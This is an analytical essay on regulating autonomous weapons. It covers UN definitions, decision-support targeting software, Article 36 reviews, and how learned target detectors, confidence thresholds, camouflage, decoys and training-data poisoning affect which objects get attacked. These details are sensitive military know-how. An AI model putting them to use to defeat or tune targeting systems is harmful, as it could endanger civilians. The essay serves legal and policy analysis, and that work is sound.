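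A definition of autonomy can also leave out the stages. Lundgren and Wood quote British doctrine from 2017, which reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, Britain could declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. A Harpy would not have met the standard, even though it scores 3 at every stage. Britain softened the definition in 2022.

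### What "identify" could leave out

Supporters of the longer list want to avoid restricting weapons that armed forces already use lawfully, such as homing missiles fired at a target a person chose. Some also think identification is a separate phase of targeting, and that naming it strengthens the link to the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. Opponents worry that if the definition covers only machines that perform every listed function by themselves, a manufacturer can escape it by giving a person a token part in one function.

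Suppose the swarm's analyst confirms 500 labels an hour, almost all of them without looking at the picture. The swarm might then fall outside the expert group's definition because a person takes part in identification, even though the machine decides which vehicles to destroy. If a change of settings would let the drones attack unconfirmed vehicles, the words "capable of" in the definition should bring the swarm back within it. The loophole therefore depends on whether the analyst's confirmation is a technical requirement or just a rule that a commander can suspend.

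Sari doubts that identification and selection can be separated so neatly. Sari argues that if people positively identify each object and the machine only applies preset criteria, the machine is in effect attacking targets that people selected. This is convincing if the machine attacks everything on a short list, but less so if the swarm can choose ten vehicles out of a hundred, since one of the ten may be parked beside a school. The analyst confirmed what the vehicle was, but nobody judged whether attacking it there would be proportionate.

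The effect of "identify" also depends on what the word means. Sari finds at least five meanings in the group's debates, and the Harpy doesn't satisfy all of them:

- Detecting an object with a sensor. The Harpy does this when it picks up a transmission.
- Matching an object to a stored target profile. The Harpy does this too, and Sari considers this the dominant meaning.
- Recognising one particular target that a person chose earlier. The Harpy doesn't do this because it has no such target.
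- Defining the target profile before the attack. People do this for the Harpy.
- Judging that an object is a lawful military objective. The Harpy only matches frequencies, so it arguably doesn't do this.

If negotiators adopted the legal meaning, the definition could exclude nearly all existing weapons, because they match patterns and don't make legal judgements. In September 2025 the group discussed a text that defined identification as scanning for possible targets and matching them to a predetermined profile. The December draft kept the word without that definition.

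The drafts also cover choices people make before launch. In the June 2026 version, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, so loading frequencies into a Harpy doesn't exclude it. But the draft excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". Like the US directive, this wording doesn't settle whether drones that chase tanks after their formation scatters are still attacking the group that people chose.

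Sari would return to "select and engage", define "select" broadly, and then ask which tasks people perform before activation and which they leave to the machine. This resembles a profile, and it would make an analyst's token confirmation easier to detect than a checklist of functions would. But governments would be left to argue about how much human work is enough, so a treaty might still need something like a limit on autonomy at each stage.

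### Software that recommends targets

Many governments concentrate on selecting and engaging targets because most automation in a weapon raises no special legal concern. The ICRC introduced the term "critical functions" in 2014 to distinguish the tasks that do raise concern from others, such as navigation and fault detection. Another reason, according to Sari, is that the law on weapons directly covers autonomous weapons because they apply force, whereas a decision-support system's output, such as a label on a map, leads to an attack only after at least one human decision.

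The expert group's August 2024 draft came close to including software of this kind. It covered systems that could identify, select and engage a target "or support the accomplishment of these tasks". By November the group had removed the reference to support. SIPRI notes that the group's later draft definition would not cover AI decision-support systems, although some argue that these systems fall within the group's mandate because they raise similar concerns. Sari cites a 2026 doctoral thesis by Mustafa Can Sati that takes a different view of the line between autonomous weapons and decision support.

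The case for paying more attention to the earlier stages is that they can settle the outcome before anyone makes the final decision. If software wrongly marks a family home as a command post, the officer starts from the false premise that the target is military. The error then distorts the proportionality judgement. Destroying the home would bring no military advantage, so any expected civilian deaths would be excessive, but the officer weighs them against the value of destroying a command post. Choosing a smaller bomb or delaying the strike until fewer people are at home doesn't correct the mistake.

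Cross-checking can help if the sources are independent and relevant to the question being decided. According to Sari, who summarises press reports and a 2026 article by Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, the Israeli targeting system Habsora compares phone, imagery and location data before it flags a target. This might confirm that a suspicious phone is at a particular address, but it would not be evidence that the phone's owner is a fighter or that no children live there. Sari also cites Dorsey and Bo on automation bias and the limits of using algorithms to corroborate intelligence.

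Sari accepts that automation sometimes reduces an operator's role to confirming its output, but still distinguishes decision support from autonomous weapons. That distinction helps in deciding what counts as a weapon, but it is a poor guide to where an unlawful attack begins. The strike with the profile (3,3,1,0) falls outside both the US and the 2026 UN definitions, so a treaty limited to those definitions would not regulate the analysis stage, where the strike is legally weakest.

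Article 57 still applies to that strike, so decision support would be regulated even if a treaty left it out. A new rule could add detail, such as a requirement to keep the footage behind each label or to record how long an officer spent checking it. A reasonable objection to going much further is that maps, informants and handwritten reports can also settle an attack's outcome in advance, and governments are unlikely to accept a treaty that regulates all military intelligence. A narrower rule for software that labels or ranks targets would cover the systems that worry critics most, though governments would still have to agree on what distinguishes a database from a recommendation.

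### Control before the attack

Both sides of that debate focus mostly on what happens once a force starts looking for a target. Britain in 2018 and Australia in 2019 took a wider view in their papers to the expert group, in which people exercise control over a weapon while designing and testing it, training its operators and planning its use, as well as during an attack.

The *Rolling text* adopted much of this approach. It called for human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life cycle, with realistic tests, training, understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias. It also recommended that a weapon be unable to significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and that people be able to deactivate it in time or that it be able to disable itself. The ICRC supported similar requirements in the draft it reviewed in August 2026, including that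 identification, selection and engagement be predictable and reliable.

Humans exercise nearly all their control over a Harpy before launch. Planners can choose an area of desert or the edge of a city, load one frequency or fifty, and limit the flight to twenty minutes or allow nine hours. None of these choices changes the profile, so someone assessing the attack's legality would learn more from the planners' limits than from the four grades.

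But early control can't meet every requirement of Article 57. A test might show that a seeker recognises the right type of radar 99 times out of 100, but not whether it will be wrong about a particular target. An engineer also can't know who will be near a target five years later. If the duty to verify concerns the particular object attacked, good design and planning can make that duty easier to meet but can't completely replace a check during the attack.

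The main legal duty at the design stage comes from Article 36 of the Protocol. A country that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 doesn't bind the United States, but the US Army has its own regulation on legal reviews. Reviewers consider how a weapon will generally be used, so they can find that a seeker is too inaccurate for use near towns, but they can't approve a particular strike in advance.

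The law is less clear about what a country has to review. The national definitions Sari collected treat a weapon as something meant to kill, injure, damage or destroy. Australia's definition includes "intangible" devices, so software can qualify, but only if someone designed or intended it to have such an effect. A program that only recommends targets is therefore unlikely to be a weapon by itself. A country could still review it as a "means or method of warfare", or as part of a larger weapon system.

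The expert group's definition could widen these reviews, perhaps by accident. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the 2026 definition refers to components "operating together". The group's chair said the meaning was essentially the same, but EJIL: Talk! explains why it may not be. In a network, one sensor might find a target, a second might confirm it and a separate launcher might attack it, and those roles can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new wording could cover a sensor just because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. Armies might then have to include ordinary cameras and radars in their weapons reviews. That would extend scrutiny to the first two stages, but might also make the reviews too large to do well.

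The *Rolling text* recommended reviewing changes to a weapon that significantly affect how it identifies, selects or engages targets. A profile could help to flag these changes. If an update raises the grade for information analysis from 1 to 3, lawyers should review the weapon again even if the missile and warhead are unchanged. But the profile wouldn't flag an update that makes the software worse at recognising ambulances without changing any grade. This is a particular concern when the software learned its task from data.

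These questions remain open after the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Jurist reports that opposition from countries including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It also reports that the conference instead told the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, without deciding its legal form. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator.

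## Learned target recognition and the limits of the profile

Older weapons recognise targets by written rules, which a commander or lawyer can read. A Harpy compares a signal with stored frequencies, and Phalanx checks an object's speed and heading. A learned detector has no written rule for what a tank looks like. Its engineers collect images that people have labelled, and a training program adjusts the software until its outputs match the labels.

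Cummings (2026) writes in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* that the vast majority of AI in weapons still follows rules, while Rajan et al. (2025) note that a growing number of deployed weapons already use machine learning. An autonomy profile doesn't distinguish between rule-based and learned recognition. If nobody can check the result, information analysis is at 3 whether the weapon matched a frequency or a pattern it learned from photographs.

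### From pixels to a reported target

Each frame from a drone's camera is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue. Detection software usually shrinks the frame to a standard size before searching it for targets. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), which tested detectors for a European defence project, used 640 by 640 pixels. Shrinking a frame 1,920 pixels wide to that size reduces a truck 30 pixels long to 10 pixels.

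The detector is a neural network, which passes these numbers through many layers. Each layer multiplies them by weights, combines the results and sends them to the next. Early layers tend to pick out edges and textures, and later ones pick out combinations, such as a row of wheels. The network then outputs many candidate boxes, each with a position in the image and a score for every class it was trained to recognize. One box might score 0.72 for "tank", 0.18 for "artillery" and 0.06 for "vehicle".

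The software then discards every box whose best score is below the confidence threshold. Many designs also remove boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one, so that one tank doesn't appear as five. If a box's score for "tank" is between 0.6 and 0.8, the operator sees it with a threshold of 0.6 but not with a threshold of 0.8.

Shrinking the frame belongs to information acquisition, and scoring the boxes belongs to information analysis. The threshold can affect both stages, because in a system that shows the analyst only clips with a box in them, it also determines which clips the analyst sees.

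Training raised the "tank" score for things labelled "tank" and lowered it for everything else. The scores may roughly match the real odds on familiar images but be far too high in snow, so a score of 0.72 doesn't mean there is a 72% chance that the object is a tank.

### Choices made before the mission

People choose which classes a detector can output. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on drone images with seven classes: artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. It has no class for civilians or ambulances, so it can only ignore a farmer with a shovel or mislabel the farmer, for example as "soldier". Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks, cars and buses into one "vehicle" class because they were testing detectors trained on civilian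 images. They point out that a person would then have to judge whether a detected vehicle was a threat. The second detector leaves more of the decision to the officer, even if both have the same grades in the profile.

People also choose the training labels, or at least check them. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, used an existing detector to draw boxes on artificial training images. They kept boxes with a confidence above 0.35, then corrected missing and false boxes by eye. Wrong labels can make a detector worse. In Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, one image generator sometimes moved the vehicles while the boxes stayed in place. A detector trained with those extra images did worse than one trained without them.

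The threshold, or response criterion, is the choice that most directly affects who gets attacked. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military vehicles. It finds 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 objects. It therefore reports 95 real targets and 198 false ones, so only 32% of its 293 reports are right. The other two rows show roughly what the same detector might do at a lower and a higher threshold:

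| Threshold | Military vehicles found | Other objects flagged | Total reports | Reports that are right | Time to check all at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 792 | 891 | 11% | 5 hours |
| Middle | 95 | 198 | 293 | 32% | 1 hour 38 minutes |
| High | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% | 33 minutes |

A low threshold puts 792 harmless objects in the queue for attack, which increases the risk to civilians, while a high threshold leaves 20 military vehicles undetected, which endangers the force's own soldiers. If an officer approves each attack and can check the footage, the profile is (2,2,1,0) in all three rows, assuming an aircrew drops the bomb by hand. But whoever set the threshold has already decided which objects the officer will consider and how rushed the review will be.

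The share of correct reports also depends on how common military vehicles are in the area. If they make up half of the 10,000 objects, the detector at the middle threshold reports 4,750 real targets and 100 false ones, so 98% of its reports are correct. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise 98% based on tests at a range with many tanks, while an army using the same software near a town could get 32%.

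### Camouflage, new sensors and bad weather

The example assumes that the 95% and 2% stay constant, but they can change with the weather, the sensor or the enemy's camouflage. Researchers usually measure a detector's performance with mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100. The score rises when the detector finds more objects, reports fewer false ones and draws its boxes more accurately. Because mAP summarises performance over a range of thresholds, a score of 60 doesn't mean the detector is right 60% of the time, and it doesn't give the number of false reports at the threshold an army would use.

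Two tests from the Dutch research institute TNO measured the effect of unfamiliar conditions. Stein and colleagues trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. The score fell from 86.6 to 56.8. Eker and colleagues trained an infrared detector on three sets of drone images and tested it on two sets it had never seen. In both studies, the researchers then added training images meant to resemble the new conditions:

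| Test images | Original detector | With extra training images |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles without camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| Covered with foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Covered with netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Under multi-spectral camouflage, which also hides heat | 75.4 | 70.9 |
| Infrared, familiar datasets | 63.3 | 63.8 |
| Infrared, new dataset with a similar view | 50.8 | 67.5 |
| Infrared, new dataset filmed from much lower | 25.6 | 52.3 |

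The extra images for the camouflage tests were ordinary photographs to which an AI image editor had added camouflage, while those for the infrared tests were real images from the new datasets. Much of the loss therefore came from a lack of suitable training data. But even with the right data, the detector scored only 52.3 on the low-altitude images, so some of the loss may have occurred because those images are harder.

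Extra training helps most when engineers know what to prepare for. Stein and colleagues also tried covering vehicles in the training data with plain black bars, which raised the overall score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 62.6, compared with 69.9 when they trained with artificial camouflage. Training on partly hidden vehicles therefore helps somewhat even if the covering looks nothing like the enemy's. But an enemy can change its camouflage after the training ends.

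A change of terrain has a similar effect. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, used artificial aerial images to adapt detectors to unfamiliar regions. This improved scores by 4% to 23% over training only on the original region, which roughly indicates how much a detector's score can drop in a new region.

Shuvo and colleagues simulated weather with light fog, blur and changes in contrast. A separate detector they trained for these conditions found only 55.5% of the labelled objects, and 62.4% of its detections were correct. A detector trained only on clear images might do worse.

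Detectors that had not been trained on military data scored lowest. Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of soldiers, tanks and other vehicles filmed in France and Norway. The best score on aerial images was 27.1%, using a measure that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the object reasonably well. On a stricter measure, no detector reached 10% for small objects in aerial images. Additional training on civilian drone images raised one detector's score from 17.5% to 27.1% for aerial views but lowered it from 26.9% to 18.9% for ground views.

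These scores probably understate how useful a detector would be to an operator. Some boxes lost points because they left out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters to someone checking whether a tank is there. Armies also train detectors on their own images, which they rarely publish. The study is stronger evidence that military training data matters than that military detectors perform poorly.

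None of these tests used decoys. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) notes that armies have long used dummy tanks to mislead aerial reconnaissance, and that they could now also spread artificial images of equipment. A good dummy does look like a tank, so raising the detection threshold may not help, since the dummy could score as high as a real one.

Civilian objects can be just as confusing without anyone intending it. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Papadopoulos et al., 2026) simulates teams of language models defending an area against drones. The simulation includes a bird and two civilian drones that approach like intruders, at similar speeds, so movement alone can't rule them out. In another version, the intruders look like stuffed birds. A recognition test for a weapon needs similarly difficult civilian objects, because a low false-alarm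 rate on empty fields is weak evidence that the rate will be low on a road full of lorries.

### Machines without separate stages

In all these tests, the detector produces a label that a person or another program can use. Engineers can also train one network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, which is called end-to-end learning. They might record thousands of flights by skilled pilots and adjust the network's weights until its commands match the pilots'. Some developers use end-to-end learning for self-driving cars.

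Such a network never has to produce the label "truck" or a list of possible targets. Hew's method of separating activities by what they produce doesn't work here, because there may be no identifiable product between the pixels and the steering command.

We can still grade the weapon by asking what people can do. If a drone of this kind finds and attacks vehicles without an operator, nobody can correct its label or veto its choice, so its profile is (3,3,3,3), or (3,3,3,2) with an abort button. But the first three grades now all record the same fact, that nobody can intervene before the attack begins, instead of describing three separate kinds of work.

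In an end-to-end drone, an operator's mark on a truck is also less reliable evidence that a human chose the target. Engineers can write a rule that makes a conventional drone's guidance software follow the marked patch of image, but in an end-to-end drone the mark may be only one of the inputs that the network learned to follow in training. In that case, the profile (0,0,0,3) rests on the assumption that the network will always follow the mark, which engineers can establish only by testing the network.

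A display could make the problem harder to notice. Designers might add a second output that shows the word "truck" and lets the operator change it. If the steering doesn't depend on that word, changing it has no effect on the drone's course, and the true grade for information analysis is 3, even though the display makes it look like 2. A tester could check this by changing the word and seeing whether the drone changes course.

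Generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, raises a related concern when it both plans and carries out an attack. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) argues that governments should ban generative AI from controlling or guiding weapons until researchers can predict when it will hallucinate, or make things up. Some of the evidence in Cummings's 2026 paper, such as GPT-4's score of 53% on spatial reasoning, is out of date because newer models are far more capable. The argument about predictability is stronger, since a model that can respond differently to the same input may pass a test once and fail it the next time. Engineers can often switch off that randomness, but they would still have to predict what the model will do in untested situations.

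### Learning after deployment

A detector can also change after an army starts using it. In the simpler case, engineers collect new footage, label it, retrain the detector and install the new version. The weapon then behaves differently from the one the army tested, but the engineers can test the new version before anyone uses it.

The harder case is a weapon that adjusts its own weights during a mission. Suppose a drone treats every vehicle it destroys as a confirmed example of an enemy truck. If it hits a bread van and nobody corrects the record, it becomes more likely to attack the next bread van. Its profile might be (3,3,3,3) on both Monday and Friday, even though it attacks different things by Friday.

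Lundgren and Wood think systems that can learn in real time almost certainly can't undergo the testing that armed forces require before fielding a weapon. So they don't want the basic definition of an autonomous weapon to include learning, since that would decide the debate against such weapons in advance. Their point supports recording learning separately from autonomy. A weapon that never learns can run without human intervention, and targeting software can learn every night even if an officer approves each attack.

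A force could reduce the risk by allowing weights to change only between missions and keeping every earlier version. An enemy could still influence the new training data, for example by parking civilian cars where the drone expects military ones. At a 2026 summit on military AI, a representative of Spain's national cryptology centre warned about such "poisoning" of data, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*.

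Governments are also discussing updates. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the UN talks, reports that some participants in 2026 wanted the text to require new training and technical support after changes to AI systems. There was also concern that the limit on changes to mission parameters covers only "significant" ones. A small change in a learned detector's weights could have a large effect on how it recognizes one type of vehicle, so it is hard to judge significance by the size of the change.

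### Additions to the profile

The simplest remedy is to write error rates and test conditions beside each grade. For the detector in the example, the note for information analysis might read: "Grade 2. Finds 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of other objects. Tested in summer, without camouflage, from 100 metres." Planners can use the two separate rates to estimate what share of the detector's reports would be correct in their own area, which they can't do with a single accuracy figure.

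Adding the note repairs the profile, because the grade still describes what a person can do and the note adds how often they will need to do it. The note is useful only if the mission resembles the test. If the test did not cover the mission's conditions, such as a forest full of vehicles under netting, the note should include a warning to the commander that the error rate is unknown.

In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) collected 565 questions about risk and sorted them into 13 categories, including the adequacy of tests, the length and area of the mission, and records of where data came from. The degree of autonomy is only one category. They used questions so that buyers could turn them into contract requirements and commanders could use them as a checklist. A short note with the most important answers seems more practical than replacing the profile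 with the full checklist, because few commanders will answer 565 questions before a strike.

The profile can also give the name or position of whoever set the threshold, and of anyone who can change it. This helps an inquiry find the person who accepted 198 false reports to get 95 real ones. An article on function allocation in Technology and Society recommends comparing each agent's responsibility for an outcome with its authority over the work. By that test, it would be unfair to hold an officer solely responsible for many false targets if only the manufacturer could change the threshold. Naming the manufacturer in the profile would show who had that authority, but not whether the threshold was a good one.

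Splitting information analysis into detection and classification would change the profile itself. Detection establishes that something is there, and classification establishes what it is. Stein and colleagues' photographs were mostly close-up, so finding the vehicle was fairly easy and the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. A system that finds vehicles by itself but leaves an analyst to identify them would get a 2 for detection and a 0 for classification. With one grade for both, a coder has to choose between 2 and 0 or write a note.

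The split works even when one network does both jobs, because the box and the label are separate outputs, each of which a person may or may not be able to correct. It doesn't help with an end-to-end network, which may produce neither. It also makes profiles harder to compare, because adding a fifth grade cuts the share of pairs of possible profiles that can be ranked from about 30% to about 19%. The split is probably still worth making for targeting software, but it is unnecessary for a missile that follows a target a pilot chose.

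### Certifying the detector

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Mary Cummings, a roboticist and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed a more radical change. Cummings argued that human control at the moment of attack often means little, because people make bad decisions under time pressure. In 1994, American fighter pilots mistook two friendly helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. Cummings would instead require "meaningful human certification" at two points. A senior person would certify that the target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. Separately, tests would have to show that the weapon can identify and engage such a target better than people can in similar circumstances.

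Under this proposal, a weapon with the profile (3,3,3,3) could be acceptable if it passed certification, and one with more human involvement could be unacceptable if its detector failed. Certification would therefore replace the profile as a test of whether a weapon is safe enough. The profile would still be needed as a description, because a certificate doesn't show whether anyone can correct the detector's mistakes.

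"Better than people" is also ambiguous when a detector can both miss targets and raise false alarms. Suppose analysts find 80 of the 100 military vehicles and wrongly flag 99 other objects. The detector finds 95 but wrongly flags 198, so it misses 15 fewer targets and endangers 99 more harmless objects. No test can show which is better until someone decides how many false alarms a missed target is worth.

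Cummings also argues in a 2026 paper that tests must take place in the physical world as well as in simulation. In an analysis of self-driving car crashes in California in 2023, half involved possible false detections, in which the car typically braked for something that wasn't there and another vehicle hit it from behind. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by others, 10% missed detections and 7% planning mistakes. According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the last two categories and discovered the more common ones on the road. These shares don't show how often the cars crashed or whether people would have driven better, but they are good evidence that designers may not foresee a system's most common failures. Cummings therefore wants governments to build shared test ranges for military AI.

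### What a legal review can test

Certification would be a new requirement, but many countries already have to review new weapons under Article 36. Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that reviewers must understand how developers trained a system and what its test results mean, though they don't have to be technology experts. In practice they will need technical experts to help them. Buchan also cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews.

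Reviewers can answer some questions about a learned detector much better than others:

| Question | What testing can establish |
|---|---|
| How many targets does it find, and how many other objects does it flag? | Error rates for each threshold, in the conditions tested |
| Does it confuse ambulances or tractors with military vehicles? | The error rate for the civilian objects that testers include |
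| Did an update make it worse? | Changes in any condition covered by the earlier tests |
| Why did it label this object a tank? | Often only a partial explanation |
| Did someone tamper with its training data? | Possibly nothing, if the fault appears only in special circumstances |
| How will it perform in conditions nobody tested? | Very little |

Even the questions that reviewers can test require a lot of data. If a detector wrongly flags none of 300 ambulances, its true error rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 ambulances without an error. The ambulances have to be separate cases, since 300 frames of the same one provide much less evidence. The 3,316 frames that Liezenga and colleagues used came from only 80 videos.

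*Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) concludes that legal reviews are essential but not sufficient. It recommends that a review identify the conditions under which a force can use a system lawfully, instead of simply permitting or prohibiting it. For a detector, those conditions could include a minimum threshold, a list of tested terrain and sensors, and a ban on changing the weights during a mission. But much of the information needed for a review belongs to the manufacturer, which may treat it as a trade secret. A government's power to demand test data and access to the model is greatest before it signs the contract.

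Learning systems can change after their first legal review, which raises the question of when a modified system is new enough to need another. Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks for guidance in the review of cyber weapons, which also change after their first review. One workable rule would be to repeat a fixed set of tests after every update and require a new review if the results get worse for any important type of object or condition.

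A reviewer would need more than an average score. In Stein and colleagues' test, adding artificial camouflage to the training data raised the overall score on camouflaged vehicles by 13.1 points, but the score for multi-spectral camouflage fell by 4.5 points. That fall could be chance, because scores varied by several points between training runs. A reviewer who saw only the overall score would not know there was a fall to investigate.
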